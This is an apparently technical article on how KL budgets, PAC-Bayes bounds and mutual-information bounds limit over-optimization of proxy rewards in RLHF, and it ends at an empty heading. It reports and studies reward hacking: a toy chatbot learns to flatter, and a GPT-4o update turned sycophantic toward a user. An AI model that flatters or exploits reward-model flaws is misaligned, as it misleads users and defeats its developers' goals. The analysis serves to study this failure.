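# PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds as budgets for optimizing a proxy

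## What is a KL budget, and why might it limit the damage from a flawed score?

A KL budget is a fixed upper limit on how far a policy may move from a reference policy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from information theory. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt or situation. For example, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Developers often tune such policies to raise a score that only approximates what they want. In two families of theorems from learning theory, the PAC-Bayes bounds and the information-theoretic bounds, a KL divergence limits how far a result selected on limited data can mislead. By analogy, a limit on divergence might also limit the harm that a flawed score can do.

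Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, and only two replies are possible, one flattering and one candid. The untuned chatbot gives each with probability one half. A second model, the reward model, gives the flattering reply a score of 3 and the candid one a 2. If the designers could score every reply themselves, they would give the flattering reply a 1 and the candid one a 2. They tune the chatbot to raise the reward model's score, and it then gives the flattering reply nine times in ten. The average reward model score rises from 2.5 to 2.9, while the average on the designers' own scale falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

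The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true reward measures what the designers want. An output's proxy error is its proxy reward minus its true reward. This error is 2 for the flattering reply and 0 for the candid one, and tuning raised its average from 1 to 1.8.

Real systems fail in a similar way. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on tuning language models, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. The model warmly affirmed a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce such behaviour. Lambert's other examples are long, confident replies that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens that a model learns to repeat because a quirk of the reward model favours them. These failures differ from ordinary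 overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. A model that flatters for reward also scores well on fresh prompts, but the score itself is a flawed measure. Over-optimization is the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

### Where the score and the penalty come from

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs roughly as follows:

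1. Developers take a pretrained or supervised language model and keep a frozen copy of it. The copy is the reference policy.
2. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model, typically itself a fine-tuned language model, to predict those preferences. Its output is the proxy reward.
4. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score minus a penalty for leaving the reference.

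In symbols, the last step seeks the policy that maximizes

E_policy[proxy reward] − beta × KL(policy || reference),

where E_policy is the average over the policy's own outputs and beta is a positive constant that the developers choose. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The idea is older than large language models, and Lambert, in *Regularization*, another chapter of the same textbook, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use it. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage of training, though some developers use an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning run.

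### KL divergence

KL divergence is the average, under one distribution, of the log of its probability ratio to another:

KL(new || reference) = sum over outputs y of new(y) × log( new(y) / reference(y) ).

The ratio inside the logarithm is the density ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For the chatbot, whose reference is (0.5, 0.5) and whose tuned policy is (0.9, 0.1),

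0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368,

or about 0.37 nats. The second term is negative because the tuned policy gives the candid reply less often than the reference did. The total can never be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. There is a reading in terms of compression, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a doctoral thesis, sets out: someone who designs a code for the reference's outputs, and then has to encode the tuned policy's outputs with it, needs that much extra length per reply on average.

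The order of the two arguments matters, and swapping them changes the chatbot's figure to 0.51 nats. If the tuned policy always flatters, KL(new || reference) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, but KL(reference || new) is infinite. The thesis explains the asymmetry with a fair die and a loaded one that lands only on even numbers. A single odd roll rules out the loaded die, but no run of even rolls can completely rule out the fair one, so KL(loaded || fair) is log 2 and KL(fair || loaded) is infinite.

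In RLHF, the new policy is the first argument of the KL divergence. Lambert says this produces a large penalty when the new policy places substantial probability on outputs to which the reference gives little. The penalty for abandoning a reply that the reference made likely is comparatively small. As a safeguard, the penalty therefore does much less to preserve good behaviour than to hold back unfamiliar behaviour. If the new policy gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference, the KL is infinite and exceeds every finite budget. This seldom happens with neural language models, because they ordinarily give every token (a word or a piece of one) some positive probability.

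Two properties carry the definition from toy replies to whole texts. The first is the chain rule. A language model builds a text one token at a time, so the log ratio of two models' probabilities for a text is the sum of their log ratios at each token. Averaging gives

KL of the whole text = expected sum, over positions, of the KL between the two next-token distributions,

where the new policy writes the preceding tokens. A reply of 200 tokens with an average divergence of 0.05 nats at each has a KL of 10 nats, so a figure in nats means little until one knows whether it is per token or per text. The total also hides where the divergence lies. The same 0.37 nats could come from a slight change of style across a long reply or from one early fork, say between "Great idea" and "Unfortunately", with every later token untouched. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL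 Divergence Between Language Models*, add that the exact sum runs over infinitely many possible strings, so that in practice people estimate it from samples, and that for models with prompts the usual figure is an average over a collection of prompts.

The other property is the data-processing inequality. If the same function is applied to the outputs of two distributions, the KL between the results is no larger than the KL between the originals. Suppose the chatbot has four possible texts, two flattering and two candid, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.25. A tuned policy that puts 0.9 on one flattering text, nothing on the other, and 0.05 on each candid one has a KL of 0.99 nats from the reference. If the texts are only labelled "flattering" or "candid", the KL between the two label distributions is 0.37 nats. A limit on whole texts is therefore useful to someone who cares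 about one trait. If the distribution of texts stays within K nats of the reference, so does the distribution of any label, score or yes-or-no behaviour determined by the text, including the proxy error, which nobody can observe directly.

### The formula that links averages to KL

Most of what follows from a KL budget rests on one identity, the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula. For a function f of the output,

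log E_ref[exp f] = max over policies of ( E_policy[f] − KL(policy || reference) ),

provided that the average on the left, over the reference's outputs, is finite. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces it to an exercise in Kullback's book of 1959 for the finite case and to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976 for the general one, with a rediscovery in statistics by Zellner in 1988. It is the main tool of PAC-Bayes theory as well. In that literature, as McLatchie (2025), in *Prior choice in PAC Bayes*, puts it, the lemma "makes the world go round".

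The proof that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives takes a couple of lines. Let the tilted distribution be the reference reweighted in proportion to exp f, that is, reference(y) × exp(f(y)) / E_ref[exp f]. Writing out the definition of KL shows that, for any policy,

KL(policy || tilted) = KL(policy || reference) − E_policy[f] + log E_ref[exp f].

The left side is at least zero, so E_policy[f] − KL(policy || reference) is at most log E_ref[exp f]. Equality holds exactly when the policy is the tilted distribution.

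Now set f to the proxy reward divided by beta and multiply through by beta. The quantity inside the maximum becomes the RLHF objective, and the policy that solves the penalized problem is therefore the reference reweighted in proportion to exp(proxy reward / beta). In the chatbot example the two scores differ by 1, so the tilt multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(1 / beta). A beta of 0.455 makes that factor 9, which takes even odds to nine to one. Some policies compare as follows at that beta:

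| Probability of flattery | Proxy reward | KL in nats | Proxy reward minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 (tilted) | 2.9 | 0.37 | 2.73 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 2.68 | 1.0 |

The penalized objective peaks at 0.9, which matches the formula. The values in the last column decrease from top to bottom. There are only two replies and the reward model scores the worse one higher, so any shift toward the higher-scoring reply lowers quality, and the penalty only limits the size of that shift.

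### Penalty and budget

With a KL budget, the problem is to maximize the average proxy reward subject to KL(policy || reference) ≤ K. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) presents this problem alongside the version with a KL penalty. The best policy in both is a tilted distribution, and under a budget, beta is set so that the KL is exactly K. A budget of 0.37 nats and a beta of 0.455 therefore give the same chatbot, and a smaller budget corresponds to a larger beta. A budget above 0.69 nats has no effect in this example, because even a policy that always flatters has a KL of only 0.69 nats.

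The correspondence between beta and a KL budget holds for one reward function at a time. If every score from the reward model doubles and beta stays the same, the odds of flattery rise to 81 to one and the KL rises to 0.63 nats. A budget of 0.37 nats would have kept the odds at nine to one. Beta is the penalty per nat, in units of reward, so the KL that a policy reaches also depends on how much the rewards differ between responses. Developers who fix beta without checking the resulting KL have therefore set no particular budget. The correspondence also holds only at the exact optimum. A training run that stops early, or searches only some of the possible policies, can end at a KL quite different from the one its beta implies.

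When there are many prompts, a budget must specify whether it limits the average KL or the KL on each prompt. Mroueh's limit applies to the KL averaged over prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the limit an "information budget" in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* and impose it on every prompt separately, which is much stricter. An average of 0.37 nats over ten equally common prompts allows a policy to leave nine of them unchanged and diverge by 3.7 nats on the tenth. If the reward model's worst errors are on that tenth prompt, limiting the average offers little protection.

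### From divergence to proxy error

The Donsker-Varadhan formula holds for any f, including functions that nobody can compute. Let f be the proxy error itself. For every policy,

E_policy[proxy error] ≤ KL(policy || reference) + log E_ref[exp(proxy error)].

This change of measure bounds an average under the new policy by the KL plus a term computed under the reference policy. The tuned chatbot's average error is 1.8. The KL is 0.368 and the reference term is log((exp 2 + exp 0) / 2), or 1.434, so the bound is 1.802. The bound is almost exact here because tilting the reference by the error would give nearly the same policy, with a 0.88 probability of flattery. Applying the formula to a multiple of the error gives other bounds, and the best multiple depends on the KL.

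The reward model's flaws and the reference's behavior fix the second term before training begins, so the new policy affects the bound only through its KL. The budget idea depends on this, but it can fail because the second term contains the average of an exponential, which is very sensitive to rare, large errors. If the reference also produced a garbled reply once in a million times, with a proxy error of 1,000, the second term would jump from 1.4 to about 986.

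The standard assumption that rules this out is that the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated scale sigma. Formally, a random quantity X with mean m is sub-Gaussian with scale sigma if

log E[exp(t(X − m))] ≤ t² × sigma² / 2 for every real number t.

A normal distribution with standard deviation sigma satisfies this inequality with equality. The inequality implies that X exceeds its mean by five sigma or more with probability below four in a million. With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding five scale units is about seven in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues place both cases in one family, where the probability of a value beyond x shrinks like exp(−x^theta) in suitable units. Theta is 2 for sub-Gaussian tails, 1 for exponential tails, and below 1 for tails they classify as heavy.

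Any bounded quantity is sub-Gaussian, with sigma at most half its range. The chatbot's original error runs from 0 to 2, so it is sub-Gaussian with sigma equal to 1. But it isn't safe to assume that real reward models are bounded. Mroueh points out that developers usually build them by putting a linear layer on top of a language model, which doesn't limit the score. Whether the tails are light then depends on the particular reward model and reference. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues (2024) write the reward as true utility plus an error term, and argue that the tails of the error are crucial to how much utility survives optimization under a KL penalty.

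Even a valid ceiling on the growth of proxy error doesn't guarantee that true reward will rise. It only limits how much true reward a policy can lose while its proxy reward goes up. The change in true reward equals the change in proxy reward minus the change in proxy error. The chatbot stayed well within a budget of half a nat, but its proxy reward rose by 0.4 and its proxy error by 0.8, so its true reward fell by 0.4.

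Treating the KL penalty as a budget makes a specific claim, which can be false, that a given divergence from the reference policy allows only a limited amount of exploitation of proxy error. Suppose the proxy reward's error is sub-Gaussian with scale sigma under the reference policy. Then the average proxy error of any policy within K nats of the reference can exceed the reference's own by at most an amount that depends only on K and sigma. This limit is the same whichever flaws the reward model has, whether or not anyone has found them, and however hard the training algorithm searched.

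## What does a PAC-Bayes bound guarantee, and what does its KL term pay for?

PAC-Bayes theory gives a limit of this kind for selecting a predictor because it did well on a finite sample. When a predictor does better than many others on the same sample, part of its advantage is probably due to chance, so its average loss there understates its loss on new data. The theorem bounds the difference using a KL divergence and the number of examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

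Suppose a mail provider has n emails, each labeled spam or not spam and drawn independently from one distribution. A hypothesis h is a spam filter. Its loss on an email lies between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The empirical loss is the average over the n emails, and the true loss is the expected loss on a new email from the same distribution. Before looking at the emails, the provider fixes a distribution P over filters, called the prior. Afterwards it chooses a distribution Q, called the posterior, by any method, and draws filters from Q to classify new mail. The names "prior" and "posterior" mark only whether a distribution depends on the data (Tasdighi, Haussmann et al., 2025, *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*), so Bayes' rule need not connect P and Q.

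Write empirical(Q) and true(Q) for the two losses averaged over filters from Q. With probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the examples, every Q satisfies

true(Q) ≤ empirical(Q) + sqrt( ( KL(Q || P) + log(2 sqrt(n) / delta) ) / (2n) ).

Because the inequality holds for all Q at once, the provider can search as long as it wants for the Q that minimizes the right side and still rely on the result.

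David McAllester proved the first bounds of this type in the late 1990s, and Matthias Seeger published a sharper form in 2002. The version above follows from *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013, also cited as 2004), which replaced a log(2n) term with log(2 sqrt(n)). At a fixed confidence level, this tightens the bound only slightly, but the old bound now holds with noticeably higher confidence. With 10,000 examples, its failure probability falls from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000.

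### The proof

Lowercase kl(a || b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, respectively.

1. Fix a single hypothesis h before seeing the data. Its empirical loss is the average of n independent numbers whose mean is true(h). For n of at least 8, Maurer shows that the average of exp( n × kl(empirical(h) || true(h)) ) over samples is at most 2 sqrt(n). Large gaps are therefore exponentially rare. This step needs independence. If all n emails were copies of one email, the empirical loss would fluctuate as much as a single observation does.
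2. Average this inequality over hypotheses drawn from P. Since P does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places. The average over samples of E_P[exp( n × kl(empirical(h) || true(h)) )] is then also at most 2 sqrt(n).
3. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/delta with probability at most delta. With probability at least 1 − delta, the sample is one for which E_P[exp( n × kl(empirical(h) || true(h)) )] is at most 2 sqrt(n) / delta.
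4. Use the Donsker-Varadhan formula, with P as the reference and n × kl(empirical(h) || true(h)) as the function f. For every Q, n times the average of kl(empirical(h) || true(h)) under Q is at most KL(Q || P) + log(2 sqrt(n) / delta). Q enters the proof only here, after the element of chance has been settled, and for that reason a single failure probability covers every Q.
5. Divide by n. The function kl is convex, so its value at the averages is no larger than its average value, which gives kl(empirical(Q) || true(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q || P) + log(2 sqrt(n) / delta) ) / n. The inequality 2(a − b)² ≤ kl(a || b) then yields the square-root form.

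The n in the denominator comes from the exponent in step 1. Each independent example adds evidence about a hypothesis, while KL(Q‖P) is counted only once, regardless of the number of examples.

Step 2 shows why the prior must not depend on the sample. If the provider could choose P after reading the emails, it could set P equal to Q, and the KL would be zero even if the chosen filter had done well only by luck. The provider can instead split the data, build P from one part and compute the bound on the rest. Getting independent data can also take work. Successive steps of a robot's run depend on one another, so Tasdighi and colleagues, who certify agents on simulated locomotion tasks, run a fixed policy for several episodes and thin out the recorded returns before they apply a bound.

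### What a given number of nats costs

With 10,000 examples, a delta of 0.05 and a KL of 1,000 nats, the logarithmic term is log(4,000), or about 8.3, so the gap is at most sqrt(1,008.3 / 20,000), or about 0.22. If filters drawn from Q misclassify 5% of the sample on average, their average error on fresh mail is at most about 27%, with 95% confidence.

The inequality in step 5, known as the kl form, is tighter. It has no simple solution for true(Q), but a computer finds the largest permitted value quickly, and for the same filters it is 21%. The advantage grows as the empirical loss approaches zero:

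| KL in nats | Gap, square-root form | True loss, kl form, if empirical loss is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Unless the KL is very small, the bound's tightness depends almost entirely on the KL per example, measured in nats. The bound is informative at a tenth of a nat per example, but at two nats the square-root form exceeds 1 and is vacuous, because the loss can't be larger than 1.

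There is also a linear form, which goes back to Olivier Catoni. The *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* proves it by the same route, with Hoeffding's inequality in step 1. For any positive lambda fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − delta, every Q satisfies

true(Q) ≤ empirical(Q) + lambda / (8n) + ( KL(Q || P) + log(1/delta) ) / lambda.

The best Q minimizes empirical(Q) + KL(Q || P) / lambda. By the Donsker-Varadhan formula, it is the prior reweighted by exp(−lambda × empirical(h)), up to normalization. This distribution is called the Gibbs posterior, after the distributions that describe particles at a given temperature. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, develops the theory in the language of statistical mechanics. A larger lambda lets Q move further from P to fit the data, but it also raises the term lambda / (8n). With 10,000 examples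 and a KL of 1,000 nats, the best lambda is about 9,000, and the gap is again 0.22. With a lambda of 1,000, the same KL would give a gap above 1.

The right weight on the KL therefore depends on the sample size n. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a close relative of the Gibbs posterior that minimizes a measure of total training error plus w times the KL. Setting w to 1 corresponds to a form of Bayesian prediction, and with noisy labels it can overfit no matter how much data there is. If some distribution a few nats from the prior misclassifies 10% of fresh examples, their formula allows the error with w = 1 to approach 28% in the worst case as n grows. The excess error disappears if w grows roughly as the square root of n. If w grows faster than n, the rule hardly learns from the data.

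### The price of choosing after seeing the data

The KL is easiest to interpret when Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h. The sum in its definition then has a single term, and

KL(Q || P) = log( 1 / P(h) ).

If the prior is uniform over M hypotheses and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the KL term is log M. The *User-friendly introduction* attributes this term to having to learn which of the M predictors is best.

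Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every filter is wrong on half of all fresh emails, and the provider tries 1,000 filters that guess at random on 100 emails. The best filter will typically make about 34 mistakes, compared with about 50 for a filter chosen beforehand. This 16-point difference comes entirely from choosing after seeing the results. The KL term for that choice is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the bound allows a gap of 0.25, which is more than the 0.16 observed here.

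A prior can give some hypotheses more probability than others. If the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the KL term is 0.7 nats when that hypothesis has prior probability one half, and 1,000 nats when it has prior probability exp(−1,000). Because the prior probabilities must add up to 1, a prior that makes the KL term small for some hypotheses makes it large for others. Choosing a prior is in effect a bet on which hypotheses will turn out to be good.

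The KL is also smaller when Q is less specific. If Q is P restricted to some set of hypotheses, the KL is log(1 / P(set)), which shrinks as the set grows. Catoni uses this to replace one selected classifier with all the classifiers that give the same answers on the sample. Under a uniform prior, spreading Q evenly over a million equally good hypotheses makes the KL 13.8 nats smaller than choosing one of them. Maurer interprets the KL as the information gained in specializing from P to Q, which normally comes from the sample. Catoni makes this precise by showing that the KL, averaged over samples, is at least the mutual information between the sample and the chosen hypothesis (how much knowing one tells about the other), with equality when P is the average of all the posteriors the learner might produce.

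Putting some prior weight on very good hypotheses helps tighten a PAC-Bayes bound, even if the prior is poor on average. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two priors, using 500 data points and a delta of 0.05. One prior splits its weight evenly between a perfect predictor and one that is wrong half the time. The other puts all its weight on a predictor with a 10% error rate. The even split has the worse average error, 25%, yet Catoni's linear bound guarantees an error of at most 6.2% from it and only 15.5% from the other. The KL term for moving all of the even split's weight onto the perfect predictor is just log 2.

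### Bounds for neural networks

For years such bounds were vacuous for large neural networks. Classical measures of complexity grow with the number of parameters, which often exceeds the number of examples. A PAC-Bayes bound is also vacuous when the posterior is a point mass, because with continuous weights and a smooth prior its KL divergence from the prior is infinite.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, got round this by working with a probability distribution over networks. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters to separate images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9, using 55,000 examples. They placed a normal distribution over the weights around each trained network, then adjusted the distribution's centre and widths to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound itself. The prior was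 another normal distribution, centred on the random initial weights.

The bounds on the error rate ranged from 16% to 22%, with KL values between 5,144 and 8,558 nats. These guarantees were loose, since the measured test error was about 3%, but they were far better than chance. In a control experiment with random labels, the network still fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its KL was 201,131 nats, or 3.7 per example, and the bound was 1.35. The KL term was therefore much larger for a network that had memorized noise than for one that had learned something, although both had about 470,000 parameters.

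Later researchers obtained much tighter bounds by training the prior on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that these bounds explain much. They compared 14 published certificates of this kind with the guarantee from simply testing a model on the held-out part, and the test gave the better guarantee in 13 cases. They also calculate that, to certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 handwritten digits with Catoni's bound, an untrained prior must give a probability of more than 5 in a trillion to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. A model that guesses digits at random achieves such a low error with a probability below 10^(−50,000). A good certificate therefore depends on a prior that already favours good predictors, which the theorem does not supply.

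### Bounds for language models

Recent work on language models derives its priors mainly from compression. If a hypothesis takes C bits to describe, a suitable prior gives it a probability of roughly 2^(−C), and the KL term for a point mass on it is about C × log 2 nats. For a fine-tuned model, the description only needs to cover the change from the original weights.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to training in which an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, supplies the reward. The basic theorem doesn't cover a language model's random replies, so they treat each reply as a fixed function of the prompt, the weights and noise independent of the model. The theorem allows any search method, so they first train a "teacher" version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4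 billion parameters, by ordinary means and without a KL penalty. They then train a "student" to imitate it by adjusting a very small number of parameters, and round each of these to one of five values. The student's changes take up on average 14,796 times less space than the teacher's, and it keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

They computed bounds in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using 439,000 to 2.5 million training prompts. The guaranteed accuracy is 9–51% above the untuned model's and 6–11% below what the student achieves. In the three domains with around half a million prompts, the penalty for generalizing to new prompts is 7–8%, which by their formula corresponds to about a hundredth of a nat per prompt. Standard fine-tuning, which adjusts far more parameters, gave vacuous bounds. No one has shown that the necessary compression is possible for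 the much larger models that companies deploy.

The same calculation applies to prompt optimization, where the hypothesis is the wording of an instruction. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts that uninformative priors can make the bound vacuous, especially with few examples. Under a uniform prior over 50-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, the KL term is 541 nats for any single prompt, and with 1,000 examples the gap is 0.52. If a better prior reduced the KL to 2 nats per token for the chosen prompt, the total would be 100 nats and the gap would be 0.23.

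*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the KL term with a count of the internal features a model uses. For GPT-2 Small, the bound on the loss is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. For Gemma-2B, the figures are 13.60 and 17.97. Both bounds are about twice the measured loss, and the GPT-2 bound becomes vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

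### Outside the guarantee

The true loss in the theorem is an average over the distribution that produced the examples, so the bound no longer applies if spammers change their methods. Zhu, Alur and Kang state that their own results fail under a change of domain unless labelled data from the new domain are available. With such data, the KL term isn't needed, because the model was chosen without looking at those data and an ordinary test suffices.

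Tuning a chatbot against a reward model causes this kind of change by itself. A bound on the reward model's error applies to new replies from the same source as the ones people compared. Training changes the policy, so its replies come from a different distribution, which favors replies that the reward model happened to score highly.

The theorem also places no condition on the quality of the labels. Catoni allows them to come from outside experts who may be faulty, so the true loss measures disagreement with whoever does the labelling. The bound limits how far the average loss on a sample can differ from the average on fresh data, and a consistent labelling mistake affects both averages equally. Suppose that in 10% of cases, always of the same kind, annotators mark a reply as good when the designers would call it flattery. A predictor that copies the annotators perfectly has a true loss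 of zero but is wrong 10% of the time by the designers' standard. Going from 10,000 examples to a million, with the KL held fixed, makes the gap term ten times smaller but does not reduce that 10% error.

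## Does limiting the information drawn from scores limit how far noise can be exploited?

A second family of bounds replaces the KL divergence from a prior with mutual information, which measures how strongly a choice depends on the data used to make it. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 replies to one prompt from a language model, has a rater score each one, and keeps the reply with the highest score. If all the replies are equally good and the scores differ only because the rater is inconsistent, the highest score is too high, and a second rating of that reply would be lower on average. The bounds limit this inflation according to how much information the choice carries about the noise in the scores.

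The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = average over x of KL( Y given X = x || Y ),

the average divergence between the distribution of Y once X is known and its distribution beforehand. It is zero when the two are independent, and swapping X and Y leaves it unchanged. If X determines Y completely and Y has finitely many values, it equals the entropy of Y, written H(Y), which is the average of log(1 / probability). An even choice among 1,000 options has an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

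### Choosing among noisy estimates

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who computes m estimates, phi_1 to phi_m, from one dataset and then decides which to report. Let mu_i be the average of phi_i over many replications of the dataset, and let T be the index that the analyst picks after seeing the results. The signal is what a replication would preserve, and the noise is what would change. If each phi_i − mu_i is sub-Gaussian with scale sigma, then

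|E[phi_T − mu_T]| ≤ sigma × sqrt( 2 I(T; phi) ).

The estimates can depend on one another in any way, and the analyst can use any selection rule, even a hunch that can't be formalized. The proof has three steps. Delta_i denotes the average of phi_i − mu_i over only the replications in which the analyst picks i.

1. I(T; phi) is the average, over the picks, of KL( phi given T = i || phi ). By the data-processing inequality, looking only at the estimate that was picked can't increase this KL, so I(T; phi) is at least the average of KL( phi_i given T = i || phi_i ).
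2. Apply the Donsker-Varadhan formula with lambda × (phi_i − mu_i) as the function. The KL for pick i is then at least lambda × Delta_i − lambda² × sigma² / 2. The best lambda is Delta_i / sigma², which gives Delta_i² / (2 sigma²).
3. Averaging over the picks gives E[Delta_T²] ≤ 2 sigma² × I(T; phi). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the bound follows.

If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, or makes it using a separate part of the data, the information is zero and so is the bias. The bias can also be zero when the choice depends heavily on the data. For example, a biologist might report the average level of whichever blood marker varies most between patients. In normally distributed data the sample mean is independent of the sample variance, so this choice doesn't bias the reported average.

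At the other extreme, the analyst reports the largest of m independent normal estimates with equal means. Each is equally likely to win, the information is log m, and the bound is sigma × sqrt(2 log m). If the analyst instead picks at random from the top m0, the information falls to log(m / m0). For 1,000 equally good candidates and normal noise with a scale of 1, the figures are:

| Choice | Information in nats | Bound on inflation | Actual inflation |
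|---|---|---|---|
| The best | 6.9 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| Random from the top 10 | 4.6 | 3.03 | 2.65 |
| Random from the top 100 | 2.3 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Random from the top 500 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Random from all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the best of 1,000 the bound is about 15% too high, and the two figures converge as m grows.

A choice draws much less information from the scores when one candidate really is better, because the same candidate tends to win in every replication. If it wins 99% of the time and the other 999 share the remaining wins evenly, the entropy of the choice is 0.125 nats and the bound is 0.5 instead of 3.7. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, one with a higher mean than the rest. As that estimate's advantage grew from one to four noise units, the bias fell along with the entropy.

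Using a lot of information doesn't always cause bias. If the analyst uses the noise in one estimate to decide which of the other, independent estimates to report, the information is about log m and the bias is zero. Russo and Zou prove a converse for the largest of several normal estimates with unit noise, where the expected squared error is at least H(T) / 8 − 2.5. But this lower bound is positive only when the entropy H(T) exceeds 20 nats, which corresponds to an even choice among nearly 500 million candidates. Their upper bound on bias grows with the square root of the information for sub-Gaussian estimates, but in proportion to the information for estimates with exponential tails.

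### From chosen estimates to trained predictors

When each estimate is an average over n independent examples, its noise shrinks by a factor of sqrt(n). Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turned this into a statement about learning. Let S be the training sample and W the hypothesis that an algorithm learns from it. If the loss of each fixed hypothesis on a fresh example is sub-Gaussian with scale sigma, then

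|E[true loss − empirical loss]| ≤ sqrt( 2 sigma² × I(S; W) / n ).

For a loss between 0 and 1, sigma is at most one half. With 10,000 emails and 1,000 nats of information, the expected gap is at most 0.22, the same figure that the PAC-Bayes bound gave for a KL of 1,000 nats. The two agree because the average KL equals I(S; W) under the best prior, as Catoni had shown. Feldman and Steinke (2017) remark in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* that both pairs of researchers used the PAC-Bayes technique and "appear to have overlooked the direct connection".

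I(S; W) is often hard to compute, but the richness of the hypothesis set can limit it. For classifiers on fixed inputs with noisy labels, Russo and Zou bound the information that the predictions carry about the labels by d × log(ne / d), where d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many labelings a set of classifiers can produce. A linear spam filter with ten features has d = 10, so with 10,000 emails the information is at most 79 nats and the expected gap is at most 0.063.

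The bound gives no guarantee when W is a continuous quantity computed exactly from the sample. Suppose a filter's only parameter is a cutoff, set at the average of some real-valued measurement of the emails. A single cutoff can hardly overfit, but its exact value contains unlimited information about the sample, so I(S; W) is infinite.

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) fixes this with a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides which example from each of n randomly drawn pairs goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information measures how much the trained hypothesis reveals about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all the pairs. Each toss carries at most log 2 nats, so the total never exceeds n × log 2. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most the square root of twice this quantity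 divided by n. The bound is informative whenever the hypothesis reveals less than half a nat per example.

### A KL budget is also an information budget

Let R stand for all the scores used in training, including their noise. Training on R produces a policy, policy_R, and Y is a reply drawn from it. Averaging policy_R over redraws of the scores gives the average policy. For any fixed reference, expanding the logarithm yields

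average over R of KL(policy_R || reference) = I(Y; R) + KL(average policy || reference).

The last term is never negative, so the information that a reply carries about the scores is at most the average KL from the reference. A policy that always stays within K nats of the reference therefore has I(Y; R) ≤ K. By Russo and Zou's bound, the noise in the score of a delivered reply averages at most sigma × sqrt(2K). With a budget of 2 nats, this limit is twice the noise scale, no matter how many training steps the developers run.

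The argument requires a reference that was fixed before the noise was drawn. If developers use an earlier checkpoint of the same run, trained on the same scores, the reference already contains some of the noise, and the KL measures only the change since that checkpoint. If they reset the reference repeatedly, the KL from the original reference can be much larger than the sum of the KLs measured between resets. For example, if the mean of a normal distribution moves in one direction in ten equal steps of 5 nats each, the steps sum to 50 nats, but the KL from the starting point is 500 nats because it grows with the square of the distance.

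Russo and Zou also examine a rule that picks each estimate with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, which softens the selection in the same way as a KL penalty. They simulated 1,000 real effects among 100,000 null ones and selected 100. The softened rule had considerably less bias than taking the top 100. It also found fewer real effects when those effects were of middling size, but when they were at least four noise units, both rules picked almost only real effects.

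### Errors that survive a redraw

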